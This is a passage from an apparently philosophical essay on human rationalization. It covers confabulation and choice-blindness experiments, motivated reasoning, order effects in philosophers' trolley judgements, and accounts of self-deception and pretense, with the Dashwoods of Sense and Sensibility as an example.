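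Such mistakes are confabulations. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses the stocking study using a definition on which a person confabulates if she answers a question instead of admitting that she doesn't know the answer, and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The definition doesn't mention a motive, and the shoppers hardly needed one to confabulate. Nisbett and Wilson designed most of their studies to give people as little reason as possible to protect their self-esteem.

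A confabulated explanation need not justify anything either. In another experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, insomniacs took an inert pill that they were told would make them alert. They fell asleep 28 per cent sooner, supposedly because they blamed their restlessness on the pill rather than their worries. When the experimenters asked why they had fallen asleep sooner, they said that sleep came more easily later in the week, or that an exam had gone well. They may have been wrong about the cause, but they were not defending a conclusion. Owen, by contrast, is rationalizing even though he can truthfully say that he would have gone if he hadn't remembered his friend's brothers.

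The stocking study is weaker evidence about when people form their reasons. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing because that was when the interviewers asked for them. A woman might have thought that the last pair had a finer knit and chosen it for that reason. If its position made the knit look finer to her, she left out a cause but did not invent a reason afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in some of their studies may have been right to think another factor mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

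Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, also objects that people who fail to report a reason may still be able to know it. Shoppers asked which of several identical pairs of stockings is best face an impossible question, and it may be rational for them to give a psychologist an implausible answer and then defend it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues against sceptics about introspection that people can introspect the process of deciding, and that the position of the stockings caused that process but was not part of it. This is a fair defence of introspection, but a shopper who says she took the right-hand pair because of its knit is making a claim about why she took it, and that claim may still be false.

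Later work also suggests that people often do know how they choose. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how much weight people said they gave to each feature of their options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also identified exactly which method they had used, two to three times as many as would do so by chance.

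This is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because they expected people to be right whenever the real causes were noticeable and plausible. As *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out, an accurate report may come from inference rather than direct awareness of the process. But the newer results undermine the idea that explanations of everyday choices are generally false. Nisbett and Wilson had picked many of their situations because they expected people to go wrong in them, although they admit that their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

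### Reasons for choosing the other face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to tell when people formed some of their reasons. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and the rest had as long as they liked.

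After excluding two people who saw through a badly performed trick, the researchers had 354 switched trials. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of them, or 13 per cent. A generous count, which included people who picked out the switched faces after learning about the trick, was no more than 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would have noticed such a switch.

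Some of the explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Someone who had pointed to a blonde woman might explain that he chose her for her dark hair. That can't have been why he chose her, so it is clear, unlike in the stocking study, that the reason came after the choice. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile, when the woman in the picture they were now holding looked solemn. Many answers were general enough to fit either face.

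Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the explanations of switched and unswitched choices. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is therefore the norm and that truthful reports are what need explaining. But the similarity doesn't establish this, because participants who looked at the right photograph and described what attracted them could be telling the truth, and those who did the same with the wrong photograph would sound like them. Participants given the wrong photograph had also been misled, since someone who has just pointed to a photograph and received one from the experimenter has good reason to think it is the same one.

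The effect extends beyond faces. The same researchers had already obtained it in three smaller computer experiments, where participants detected between 19 and 37 per cent of the switches. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

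These experiments show that people can sincerely give a reason for a choice within seconds of making it, even when that reason played no part in the choice. They don't show how often people do this when nobody is deceiving them, or whether people would do it for a decision that mattered to them. The participants also differ from the usual picture of a rationalizer clinging to a conclusion, because they were defending an option they had just rejected.

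### Julie and Mark

Schwitzgebel and Ellis retell a case from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in Europe, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, tell no one, and find that it strengthens their relationship. Most people who hear the story say that it was wrong. A person might first object that it could cause birth defects. When the interviewer reminds her about the birth control, she says that it will damage their relationship. When the interviewer answers that objection too, she tries another, and eventually says that she can't explain why it is wrong but just knows that it is. This is called *moral dumbfounding*. Haidt thinks that an emotional commitment to purity, grounded in disgust, drives the judgement, and that the reasons come afterwards.

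Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) disputed this interpretation, arguing that many people do not believe the story's assurance that the act was harmless. If so, a participant who keeps returning to harm is sticking to a reason the interviewer has told her to give up, rather than making one excuse after another. She might also think the siblings were wrong to take the risk even if nothing bad came of it, just as someone is wrong to gamble the rent money even if he wins.

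The order of events can't settle this dispute. Haidt's participant announces her verdict before she offers her second or third reason, but her first reason may have convinced her. Even if she found all her reasons after the verdict, the woman who kept changing her argument against torture did the same. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow looking for reasons afterward when the person has good reason to trust her intuition. On their view, Haidt's participant is rationalizing if disgust made her sure of her verdict and also affected which arguments she found convincing.

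## Reasoning toward a favoured conclusion

Disgust may have influenced Haidt's participant in two ways, and on the motivated account this double influence is the mark of rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call such an influence a *distorting factor*. It leads someone to favour a conclusion without being good evidence for it, then biases her search for reasons and the standard she holds them to. Her final justification doesn't mention it.

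Each part of this definition excludes some cases. A woman may favour a theory only because her old teacher invented it, but if she tests it as strictly as she would any other, she is reasoning fairly. Someone who keeps extra change she was given by mistake and says only that she wanted the money is not rationalizing, because she has not hidden her motive or tried to justify what she did. The reader who distrusts the ice-cream manufacturers' study is biased against it, but for a good reason.

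Dana's wish for the $20 meets the whole definition. It makes her want saying nothing to be all right, and it lets her accept claims she might otherwise question, such as that almost everybody keeps extra change. She does not mention wanting the money in any of her excuses. She need not notice any of this. According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, a preference can affect which facts come to mind, how long a person thinks about an objection, which authorities she trusts and how plausible she finds an argument, even while she believes she is weighing both sides evenly.

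### Tests A and B

Schwitzgebel and Ellis pair Newspaper with a second case, Kant-Hater. Mitchell, a graduate student, has to read Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* for a seminar. He loathes its obscure writing and what seems to him an authoritarian tone, and he doesn't fully understand the book or the scholarship on it. The first critic he comes across condemns most of the book's central arguments. Mitchell adopts the criticism at once, with little thought about how a Kantian might answer, and uses it to justify rejecting the arguments. He would happily replace it with equally harsh criticism, but he doesn't look at anything more charitable.

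To diagnose such cases, Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask what would have happened if the person's reasons or preferences had been different:

- Test A: without the justifications you offer, would you have been about as confident of the conclusion anyway, whether you found other justifications or gave up looking for them?
- Test B: without your preference for the conclusion, would you have thought those justifications too weak to support that much confidence?

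Answering yes to both suggests rationalization.

Dana's answer to Test A is probably yes, since she had other excuses ready if the papers had been dry. The story nearly settles Test B, because Dana would have thought it plainly wrong for a stranger to keep the money. But replacing Dana with a stranger removes her grievance as well as her preference, since the seller never sold the stranger wet papers. A fairer comparison would keep the grievance and remove the gain, for example by having Dana buy the paper for her office and hand in all the change. If she would then have told the seller about his mistake despite the wet papers, it was the money that made her excuses seem good enough.

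Mitchell also gets a yes on Test A, since he would have adopted the next hostile critic's view just as quickly. For Test B, compare him with a classmate who understands the book no better but doesn't mind the style. The classmate would hardly reject most of Kant's arguments on the word of the first critic he happened to read. But Mitchell is rationalizing only if his distaste is poor evidence that the arguments fail. One might doubt that it is, since obscure writing sometimes hides bad arguments. Schwitzgebel and Ellis simply ask us to suppose that his dislike of Kant is not good grounds for this conclusion.

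Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the tests diagnostic, and say that passing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationalizing. Someone can rationalize without passing Test A, because some people need an excuse. Owen, who wanted to stay in bed instead of helping his friend move, would have gone if he hadn't thought of one. Someone can also rationalize without passing Test B, because a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds a good reason. Suppose a landlord who always looks for a pretext to keep the deposit finds a hole burnt in the floor that will cost more than the deposit to repair. An impartial person would let him keep the deposit, but on Schwitzgebel and Ellis's view he may still be rationalizing.

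That verdict may be wrong, because the landlord may have come to base his belief on the hole itself. If he would return the deposit on learning that the hole was there before the tenant moved in, the hole has become his reason. If he would instead keep the money and start complaining about scuffed paint, the hole was only the best excuse available. Test B doesn't distinguish these cases because it depends on how an unbiased person would judge the reason, and an unbiased person would accept it in both.

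Schwitzgebel and Ellis give no example of someone who satisfies both tests without rationalizing, but the ice-cream reader is one. He is already fairly confident that the study is flawed before he reads it, and he would have remained so without the oddity he found in the list of participants, so he satisfies Test A. He also satisfies Test B, because he would not have thought the oddity enough to condemn a study he had no suspicions about. Yet he is still reasoning well. The tests can show that a preference made the difference, but someone still has to judge whether the preference was well founded.

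### How far a wish can carry a belief

Owen's need for an excuse fits much psychological research. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that a person who wants to reach a certain conclusion tries to build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if she succeeds. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine them into new beliefs. A student who wants to believe that he will do well may remember more of his successes than his failures, and work out a theory of why people with his personality succeed. He feels objective because he doesn't realize that he has used only part of what he knows, or that he might have been able to justify the opposite conclusion.

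Kunda presents evidence that people's wishes shift their beliefs, but only within limits set by what they already think. In one of the experiments she reviews, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech were less opposed to it afterwards than a comparison group, but they still opposed it. In another, participants described a boring task as very enjoyable and intriguing. Their rating of it then rose from −0.45 to 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, which was still much less favourable than their description.

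Kunda, Sanitioso and Fong also selected extraverts and introverts, and led some of them to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts saw themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait. But whatever they had heard, the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. A further study suggests that memory plays a part in this shift. Participants who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and tended to recall them first.

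People also sometimes accept conclusions they would much rather avoid. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention philosophers whom Peter Singer has convinced that members of the upper and middle classes should give most of their wealth to charity. Presumably, few of them wanted this to be true.

A wish therefore has more influence where the evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. Kunda describes a study by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg in which people's tendency to see themselves as above average was stronger for ambiguous traits, which each person could define in a flattering way. The tendency weakened when the experimenters supplied a definition. Schwitzgebel and Ellis expect moral questions to be especially open to rationalization because they are often vague in the same way. Dana couldn't have persuaded herself that the bill was a $1 bill, but she could persuade herself that it was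 fair to keep it, because "fair" has no exact meaning.

Kunda was answering critics who, in the 1970s, had argued that all this research could be explained without motives. For example, a student who usually does well may blame a bad mark on the exam because failing is unlike him, and he would draw the same inference about someone else with his record. Kunda's reply relies partly on experiments like the one with the boring task, which come from research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with how they see themselves. In these experiments, people change their attitudes only when they are aroused and can't attribute the arousal to something else. If they were calmly inferring their opinions from their behaviour, it is hard to see why the arousal or its source should matter. This is good evidence that a motive is involved in those experiments, though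 it doesn't prove the same of every self-serving belief.

### Bias without a wish

Kunda defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about how the reasoning turns out. The factors that distort reasoning need not be motives in this sense. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's examples include self-interest, but also racial bias and overcommitment to what one said yesterday. This raises the question of whether an account of rationalization as motivated reasoning has to require a motive in Kunda's sense.

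In 2007, Schwitzgebel compared two rough definitions of rationalizing a moral conclusion. On the "goal" account, a person rationalizes when she reasons with the aim, conscious or not, of justifying the conclusion. On the "predetermination" account, she rationalizes when something other than moral considerations would have led her to the conclusion almost regardless of how good the reasons were. Reasoning can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a man wonders whether it is morally acceptable to ask out a co-worker, mainly because he hopes to find that it is. He concludes that it is, but would have concluded otherwise if it had been wrong. He had a goal, but his conclusion was not predetermined. Now suppose someone enchanted by the idea of a communist revolution sincerely wants to reject any revolutionary act that is wrong, but can't think straight about it and approves of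 almost anything. She wasn't trying to justify her conclusion, but it was predetermined.

Schwitzgebel thought the revolutionary was the better example of rationalizing, so he preferred the predetermination account. When a reader replied that the revolutionary was just reasoning badly, he agreed that it wasn't a great example. His 2016 account with Ellis combines parts of both definitions. As on the goal account, the person aims to justify a conclusion she already favours, but this is a fault only if an irrelevant influence has corrupted her reasoning, which is closer to the predetermination account. On the 2016 account, the man with the co-worker is not at fault.

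A rationalizer always wants to show that her conclusion is reasonable, but she need not want it to be true. The college-admissions experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner illustrates this. The applicants' mixed records left participants free to decide which criterion mattered more. Participants who scored high on aversive racism tended to favour the criterion a Black applicant was weaker on, while the others did not. This difference gives an answer to Test B for the group as a whole.

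Schwitzgebel and Ellis suppose that most of the high scorers would disavow prejudice. If so, many of them may have wished to be fair, and would have been pleased to find the Black applicant stronger. A reaction they would not have endorsed biased them, and they then wanted to justify their low assessment, as anyone would who had to account for one. It seems a mistake to say that rationalization requires a wish for the conclusion itself, because that would mean these participants were not rationalizing, while a manager who openly hoped to hire a White candidate and reasoned in the same way was.

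### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The order in which someone hears two stories is even less like a wish. In the Switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and you can save them by diverting it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, and many think it is fine to flip the switch. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented such pairs of stories in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who read Push first tended to judge Switch just as harshly, while those who read Switch first usually approved of it and still condemned Push.

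Philosophers' judgments were no more stable than other people's. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that philosophers gave the two stories the same rating 54 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 73 per cent when Push came first. Among those with a PhD and expertise in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent.

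The experimenters then asked about the *Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers often use it to explain why one may flip the switch but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. The experimenters had also varied the order of a second pair of stories, about moral luck, the question of whether a drunk driver is worse for having hit a girl instead of a tree. Endorsement was 70 per cent when both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to treat the cases differently, and 28 per cent when both came in the opposite order. Schwitzgebel concluded that the philosophers' skill here lay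 mainly in choosing principles to rationalize judgements that covert factors had already produced.

One reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that on some views of ethics people ought to find principles this way, by starting from judgements about particular cases and looking for a principle that underlies them. Schwitzgebel replied that someone could reach the truth by rationalizing and even defend it soundly. But if an influence that philosophers would not endorse can shift their principles so easily, the principles are probably not producing their judgements.

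The reply establishes that these endorsements were badly supported, but not that they were rationalizations. The motivated account requires the distorting factor to bias the search for reasons as well as the starting point. A doctor with a faulty thermometer may conclude that a healthy patient has a fever and look for an infection to explain it. The fault misleads her, but it doesn't make her careless about evidence of infection. Similarly, a philosopher who read Switch first may have weighed the doctrine carefully against judgements that she had no reason to distrust. Dana's inference about Julio also started from a corrupted belief but was not itself biased. To show that the philosophers were rationalizing, one would want evidence that the order also made them miss objections to the doctrine or accept poorer arguments for it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis themselves put "rationalize" in quotation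 marks when they cite these results.

A 2015 follow-up by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, complicated the evidence further. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or Drop, a variant in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim so that nobody has to touch him. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering.

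Order again had a large effect. Among philosophers and others combined, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45 per cent when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect measurably reduced the effect, although people in the reflective group took about twice as long to answer. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26 to 56 per cent. This was a larger shift than other philosophers showed, though the researchers warn against reading much into the difference. The researchers also described responses to a disaster either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die, with the same numbers in both versions. The philosophers chose the riskier response 32 per cent of the time when the wording was about people saved and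 79 per cent when it was about deaths.

But the effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, a negligible difference. Only 66 of the philosophers had taken part under conditions close to those of 2012 without knowing the earlier research, too few to settle whether the original finding was a fluke. Another question gave some sign that principles follow judgements. Asked whether it is better or worse to harm one person face to face in order to help several, 32 per cent of the philosophers who had read Drop said that it was better, against 22 per cent of those who had read Push. We can be confident that irrelevant influences change expert judgements about particular cases, but much less confident that experts then adopt general principles to match.

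### Small distortions that add up

Influence of this kind comes in degrees, so rationalization does too. Miguel's preference raised his slight opinion to moderate confidence. Under Test B, whether he is rationalizing depends on whether a slight opinion is close enough to moderate confidence to count as "about that much confidence."

Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that a person who is slightly biased on each of many questions may reach a very different position from someone without the bias. Suppose a juror hears ten independent pieces of evidence that exactly balance, so that the odds of guilt should be even. Because she dislikes the defendant, she judges each piece to be a fifth more favourable to guilt than it is. Her odds are then 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6 to 1, which makes her 86 per cent sure that he is guilty. Each of her ten judgements is only slightly wrong, so a critic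 who checked them one by one might accept them all.

Knowledge and intelligence do not obviously protect against rationalization, since they also make it easier to find arguments. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine an ethicist who wants to steal a library book and can justify the theft under half a dozen ethical theories. They cite a review by Stanovich, West and Toplak, which found that people's tendency to favour their own side in an argument is largely independent of intelligence. The evidence that experts rationalize more than other people is weak, though. Schwitzgebel and Rust measured how well moral opinions matched behaviour among ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields. If ethicists were unusually good at adjusting their opinions to suit what they do, their opinions and behaviour should have matched more closely, but the correlations were low to moderate and similar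 in all three groups.

### What rationalizing costs

One might reply that a philosopher's motives are her own business, and that the rest of us should care only whether her arguments are good. Mitchell's dislike of Kant doesn't make his borrowed criticism any less sound. Colleagues will soon refute bad arguments, and good ones will survive wherever they came from. Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider this defence, along with the related idea that a research community benefits from stubborn advocates for unpopular views, even if the advocates are individually unreasonable.

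Moral arguments are hard to judge, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that colleagues will be an especially poor filter if many people in the community favour the same conclusions for the same irrelevant reasons. Kant argued that women and servants should not vote because their existence is "only inherence", meaning roughly that they depend on others. They admit that we can only guess what led him to this, but few of his contemporaries favoured votes for women or servants, and a reader who already agreed with the conclusion had little reason to look hard at the argument. The point about advocates is stronger, though it doesn't require rationalization, since a person can make the best case for an unlikely theory without being convinced of it.

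Even a perfect way of filtering out bad arguments would leave the people who make them with beliefs they shouldn't have, or with too much confidence in their beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Ellis name this harm first, and it occurs even when the rationalizer happens to be right. The juror who is 86 per cent sure on balanced evidence may vote to convict, and her confidence will also affect how she interprets whatever she hears next.

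Rationalizing also hinders criticism from others. When someone gives her real reasons for a belief, listeners can question both whether the belief is true and whether the reasons support it. Even people with no view about the conclusion can make the second kind of criticism. I may have no idea whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, but I can tell you that a prediction on television is a poor reason to think so. If that was your real reason, you should now be less sure. But if Dana's friend proved that the newspapers were dry when she bought them, Dana would move on to another excuse. Her wish for the money never comes up, so nobody can criticize it.

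The same thing happens when people examine themselves. Someone who asks whether her reasons are good enough will examine the ones she cites, and she will probably keep her belief even if she finds them weak. Trying harder may backfire, because people who look for bias in their own thinking and find none may conclude that they have been objective and become more confident. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence.

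This account of the two harms assumes that people who are not rationalizing usually know and state their real reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis concede that this kind of self-knowledge may be much rarer than philosophers have supposed. If it is, honest people also leave their critics arguing with the wrong reasons fairly often, and rationalizing makes an existing problem worse.

The last cost is distrust. People tend to notice rationalization in others more than in themselves. Suppose Sara sees Camila rationalizing and trusts her less. When Sara learns that Camila thinks Sara is the one rationalizing, she takes this as further proof of Camila's poor judgement. Camila notices Sara's growing suspicion and becomes more suspicious in turn. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how group loyalties affect what people believe, describes the same cycle between rival groups and observes that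 it can start from an accurate perception. One side correctly sees that the other is being closed-minded and resents it. The other side can't see its own closed-mindedness, so it thinks the resentment is unprovoked.

Sara may be right about Camila, but she may also be looking for an excuse not to listen. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that being quick to accuse others of rationalizing can be a rationalization, because it gives the accuser a respectable-sounding reason to dismiss views they already wanted to reject.

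## Self-deception and pretending to deliberate

People who accuse someone of rationalizing often think she knows better. A reader may suspect, for example, that Dana never quite believed her own case for keeping the $20. According to the self-deception account, knowing better in this way is part of rationalizing.

### Whether self-deceivers know the truth

A dealer who deceives a customer about a car's mileage knows the real figure and intends the customer to believe a false one. If people deceived themselves in the same way, they would have to believe two contradictory things at once and carry out a plan to fool themselves while knowing the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* calls the first problem the static paradox and the second the dynamic paradox.

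The philosophers Robert Audi and Alfred Mele avoid the paradoxes in different ways. In his commentary on Mele's *Real self-deception* (1997), Audi argues that a self-deceiver sincerely says one thing, or tends to say it, while at some level knowing or truly believing the opposite. A woman might sincerely say that her husband is faithful although part of her knows he isn't. As Mele summarizes this view in a later paper, she has no false belief that he is faithful, only an unconscious true belief that he is not. In *Self-Deception and Practical Reasoning* (1989), Audi also requires that one of her wants explain her condition in the normal way. It would not be enough if she wanted a neuropsychologist to manipulate her brain and he produced the same condition by doing so.

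Audi's view of self-deception resembles his definition of rationalization. A rationalizer cites a reason that does not explain what she did, and a self-deceiver avows a view that she does not hold. Both can be sincere. Self-deception also gives people a use for rationalizing. The woman will keep meeting evidence of the affair, so she needs to explain away her husband's late nights. Kent Bach, in another commentary on Mele, lists rationalizing as one of three ways to keep an unwelcome thought out of mind, along with diverting one's attention and cluttering one's mind with thoughts that fit what one wants to be true.

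Mele argues that people can deceive themselves without ever knowing the truth. He thinks it is enough that:

1. the belief the person acquires is false;
2. her motives bias her treatment of the evidence;
3. this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way;
4. the evidence she has supports the opposite belief more strongly.

In one of his examples, a journal rejects Don's article. Don hopes that the rejection was a mistake, and when he reads the referees' comments he decides that they misunderstood a crucial but complex point. A few weeks later he rereads the article and the comments more impartially and sees that the referees were right. Don need not have known this the first time, because his hope made their criticisms look weaker than they were.

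Mele finds support in a study by Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light consumers. The worried women may have looked harder for flaws or read less carefully. In either case, they need not have first found the article convincing and then talked themselves out of it.

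Audi objects that Mele's conditions include people who are merely mistaken. He imagines wanting to believe that mechanical failure caused a plane crash, and seeking out people he expects to agree. One of them, Eva, believes it was a bomb and convinces him with a good argument. In fact it was mechanical failure, and his evidence as a whole, though hard to assess, points that way. He seems to meet all four conditions, but he is content with his new belief and isn't suppressing anything. Mele could exclude this case by requiring the bias to favour the belief it produces, but that would not answer Audi's deeper objection that self-deception involves a tension between what a person says and what she knows.

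The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim looked for this hidden knowledge directly and found that people who wrongly said a recorded voice was not their own still had the skin responses that go with recognizing it. Mele replies that a skin response may not require a belief, and that another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances.

In a study by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people held a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it. The researchers then told some of them that a healthy heart increases tolerance and others that it decreases tolerance, and repeated the test. There was considerable evidence that participants tried to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them unconsciously knew what they were doing. Mele answers that they only had to want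 a healthy heart and believe that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. Desires and beliefs can change what someone does without her believing, at any level, that she is trying to change it.

In his commentary, William Talbott makes a better case that self-deception involves something like a strategy. People with a self-deceptive belief can be very resourceful in avoiding the conclusion that they hold it because they want to, and Talbott infers that they bias their thinking intentionally. Mele grants that a person may intentionally ignore unpleasant evidence, but denies that she must therefore intend to deceive herself, just as a man who intentionally flips a light switch may start an electrical fire without intending to.

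Mele's examples make it hard to claim that everyone with a self-serving belief secretly knows the truth. D'Cruz accepts that Mele describes many biased beliefs well, but he argues that rationalizing is different. His example is Fred, who, like Don, has had a paper rejected. Fred tells himself that his work is too creative for the journal, that it is unreasonable to expect him to read everything, and that the referees are lazy or plan to steal his ideas. According to D'Cruz, Don was trying to find out whether the rejection was fair, whereas Fred wants only a plausible story. Fred can want such a story even while knowing that it does not establish his conclusion.

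### The Dashwoods' promise

D'Cruz takes his main example from the second chapter of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. When Mr. Dashwood dies, his estate passes to his only son, John, leaving his second wife and their three daughters with a small income. On his deathbed he makes John promise to take care of them. John decides to give his half-sisters £3,000, and the thought of his own inheritance makes him feel generous. His wife, Fanny, then tries to change his mind.

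Fanny asks how John could rob his only child of so large a sum. She says half-sisters are hardly relations at all, and his father was probably light-headed when he asked. John recalls that his father never named a figure. He cuts the gift to £500 for each sister, then suggests paying their mother £100 a year instead. Fanny objects that they will be "completely taken in" if Mrs. Dashwood lives fifteen years, because the payments would then total the £1,500 he had just proposed. John agrees that a regular payment takes away one's independence, and decides that £50 now and then will keep his promise. Fanny replies that the women will live so cheaply that they can't need more, and that he owes his father no particular gratitude, since the old man would have left nearly everything to them if he could. By the end John thinks it unnecessary, and perhaps improper, to do more than a few neighbourly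 kindnesses.

D'Cruz sorts these moves into three types but doesn't claim that the list is complete. *Pseudo-reasons* only seem relevant. Fanny complains that an annuity earns no thanks, but whether the women will thank John has no bearing on what he owes them. It is also irrelevant that he owes his father no gratitude, because his obligation comes from a promise.

*Weak reasons* are relevant, but John and Fanny give them too much weight. John ought to think about his son, but a decent gift to the sisters is unlikely to leave the boy in need. His father's state of mind would also matter if the father had been raving, but Fanny is only guessing that he was.

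The third type consists of claims that are hard to check. Fanny says that "people always live forever when there is an annuity to be paid them" and that in some years she and John might find it inconvenient to spare even £50. John can't refute either claim, and both let him give as little as he likes.

D'Cruz also counts the women's cheap living as a pseudo-reason, which seems wrong. John has promised to make them more comfortable, so their needs do bear on how much he should give. Fanny's remark is better described as a weak reason, and a very bad one, since she argues that they will be comfortable by pointing out that they will have no carriage, no horses, hardly any servants and no company.

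### Three claims that seem incompatible

Cases like this one puzzle D'Cruz because he accepts three claims about them:

1. *Deliberative exclusivity.* Nobody can, in full consciousness, reach a belief directly by weighing considerations that she does not regard as relevant to its truth.
2. *Non-naïveté.* Rationalizers know that their considerations are not enough to establish their conclusions.
3. *Deliberative weighing.* Those considerations still play an essential part in forming the conclusion, and do so through their content.

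Nearly all the philosophers D'Cruz discusses accept the first claim, even when they disagree about what belief is. In Richard Foley's example, someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. The offer might convince you that it would pay to believe this, but it would not convince you that it is true. A wish can still affect belief indirectly, as it did in Kunda's experiments.

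D'Cruz defends the second claim by saying that the Dashwoods are not fools and that we would not despise them if they were simply deluded. The third claim explains why they have to work so hard. John can't just decide that he owes his sisters nothing, and no one could talk himself into cheating by reflecting that the sky is blue.

If John comes to believe that he owes his sisters almost nothing by weighing what Fanny says, then by the first claim he must regard what she says as relevant to whether that belief is true. By the second claim, he knows that what she says is too weak to justify it. But a person can know that a reason is insufficient and still think it relevant, so the two claims don't quite contradict each other. John may know that his son's interests don't settle the matter and still count them. To make weak reasons as puzzling as pseudo-reasons, D'Cruz also needs to assume that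 people can't consciously form beliefs on grounds they recognize as too weak.

That assumption is plausible but more contentious than the first claim. D'Cruz himself discusses Daria, a friend of the philosopher Adam Elga, who conceded that the evidence was against astrology but said she still believed in it because it made her happy. D'Cruz leaves open whether she really believed in it.

His solution is that rationalizing is a pretense and does not end in belief. The Dashwoods pretend to be trying to find out what John owes, and then pretend to have found out. The first claim does not apply to them because it restricts only how people arrive at beliefs. They can also know that their reasons are insufficient, because people easily pretend things they know to be false. The reasons still matter because a pretense needs convincing material. A reader stops being absorbed in a novel when its plot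 makes no sense, and John would stop being absorbed in the story if Fanny contradicted herself too openly. D'Cruz, in *Rationalization is Imaginative*, says that the story must be "believable" in the sense that a person can imagine it richly enough to engage his desires and emotions.

D'Cruz thinks that John still knows the truth but is not thinking about it. If it came to mind, the rationalization would collapse, much as a film stops absorbing a viewer who starts noticing how it was made. Until then, the pretense can do most of what a belief does, including guiding how John uses his money.

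Pretending normally has little effect on what people believe or feel afterwards. But D'Cruz borrows Tamar Gendler's idea of *contagion*, in which people come to believe what they pretend, or to act and feel as if they believed it. John, for example, may be genuinely outraged if someone later accuses him of breaking his promise.

D'Cruz compares the rationalizer to the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers to seem patriotic, and so doesn't care what his audience believes about history. He misleads them about what he is doing, whereas a liar misleads people about the facts. On D'Cruz's view, a rationalizer misleads himself as well as others about what he is doing.

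### Reasons that change the outcome

If D'Cruz is right, the reasons a person cites can strongly influence what he decides. John intends to hand over £3,000, and presumably would have if Fanny had said nothing. Her points change his mind one after another, and he then cites them as his grounds. This contradicts the causal-inefficacy account.

Fanny herself fits the causal-inefficacy account much better. She wants to keep the money from the start, and when one argument meets resistance she finds another. The same arguments in a single conversation therefore lead one person to a conclusion that the other already held, although both are rationalizing.

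D'Cruz's two papers differ in emphasis. In discussing Fred, D'Cruz says that rationalizers have usually settled on a conclusion before they start, which is true of Fanny but not of John. In discussing the Dashwoods, D'Cruz says that they are never guaranteed to reach the conclusion they want. The two remarks are compatible if a person's wish determines which conclusion he aims at and the available arguments determine whether he reaches it. That would also explain why Owen needed an excuse before he could stay in bed.

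### People who don't seem to be pretending

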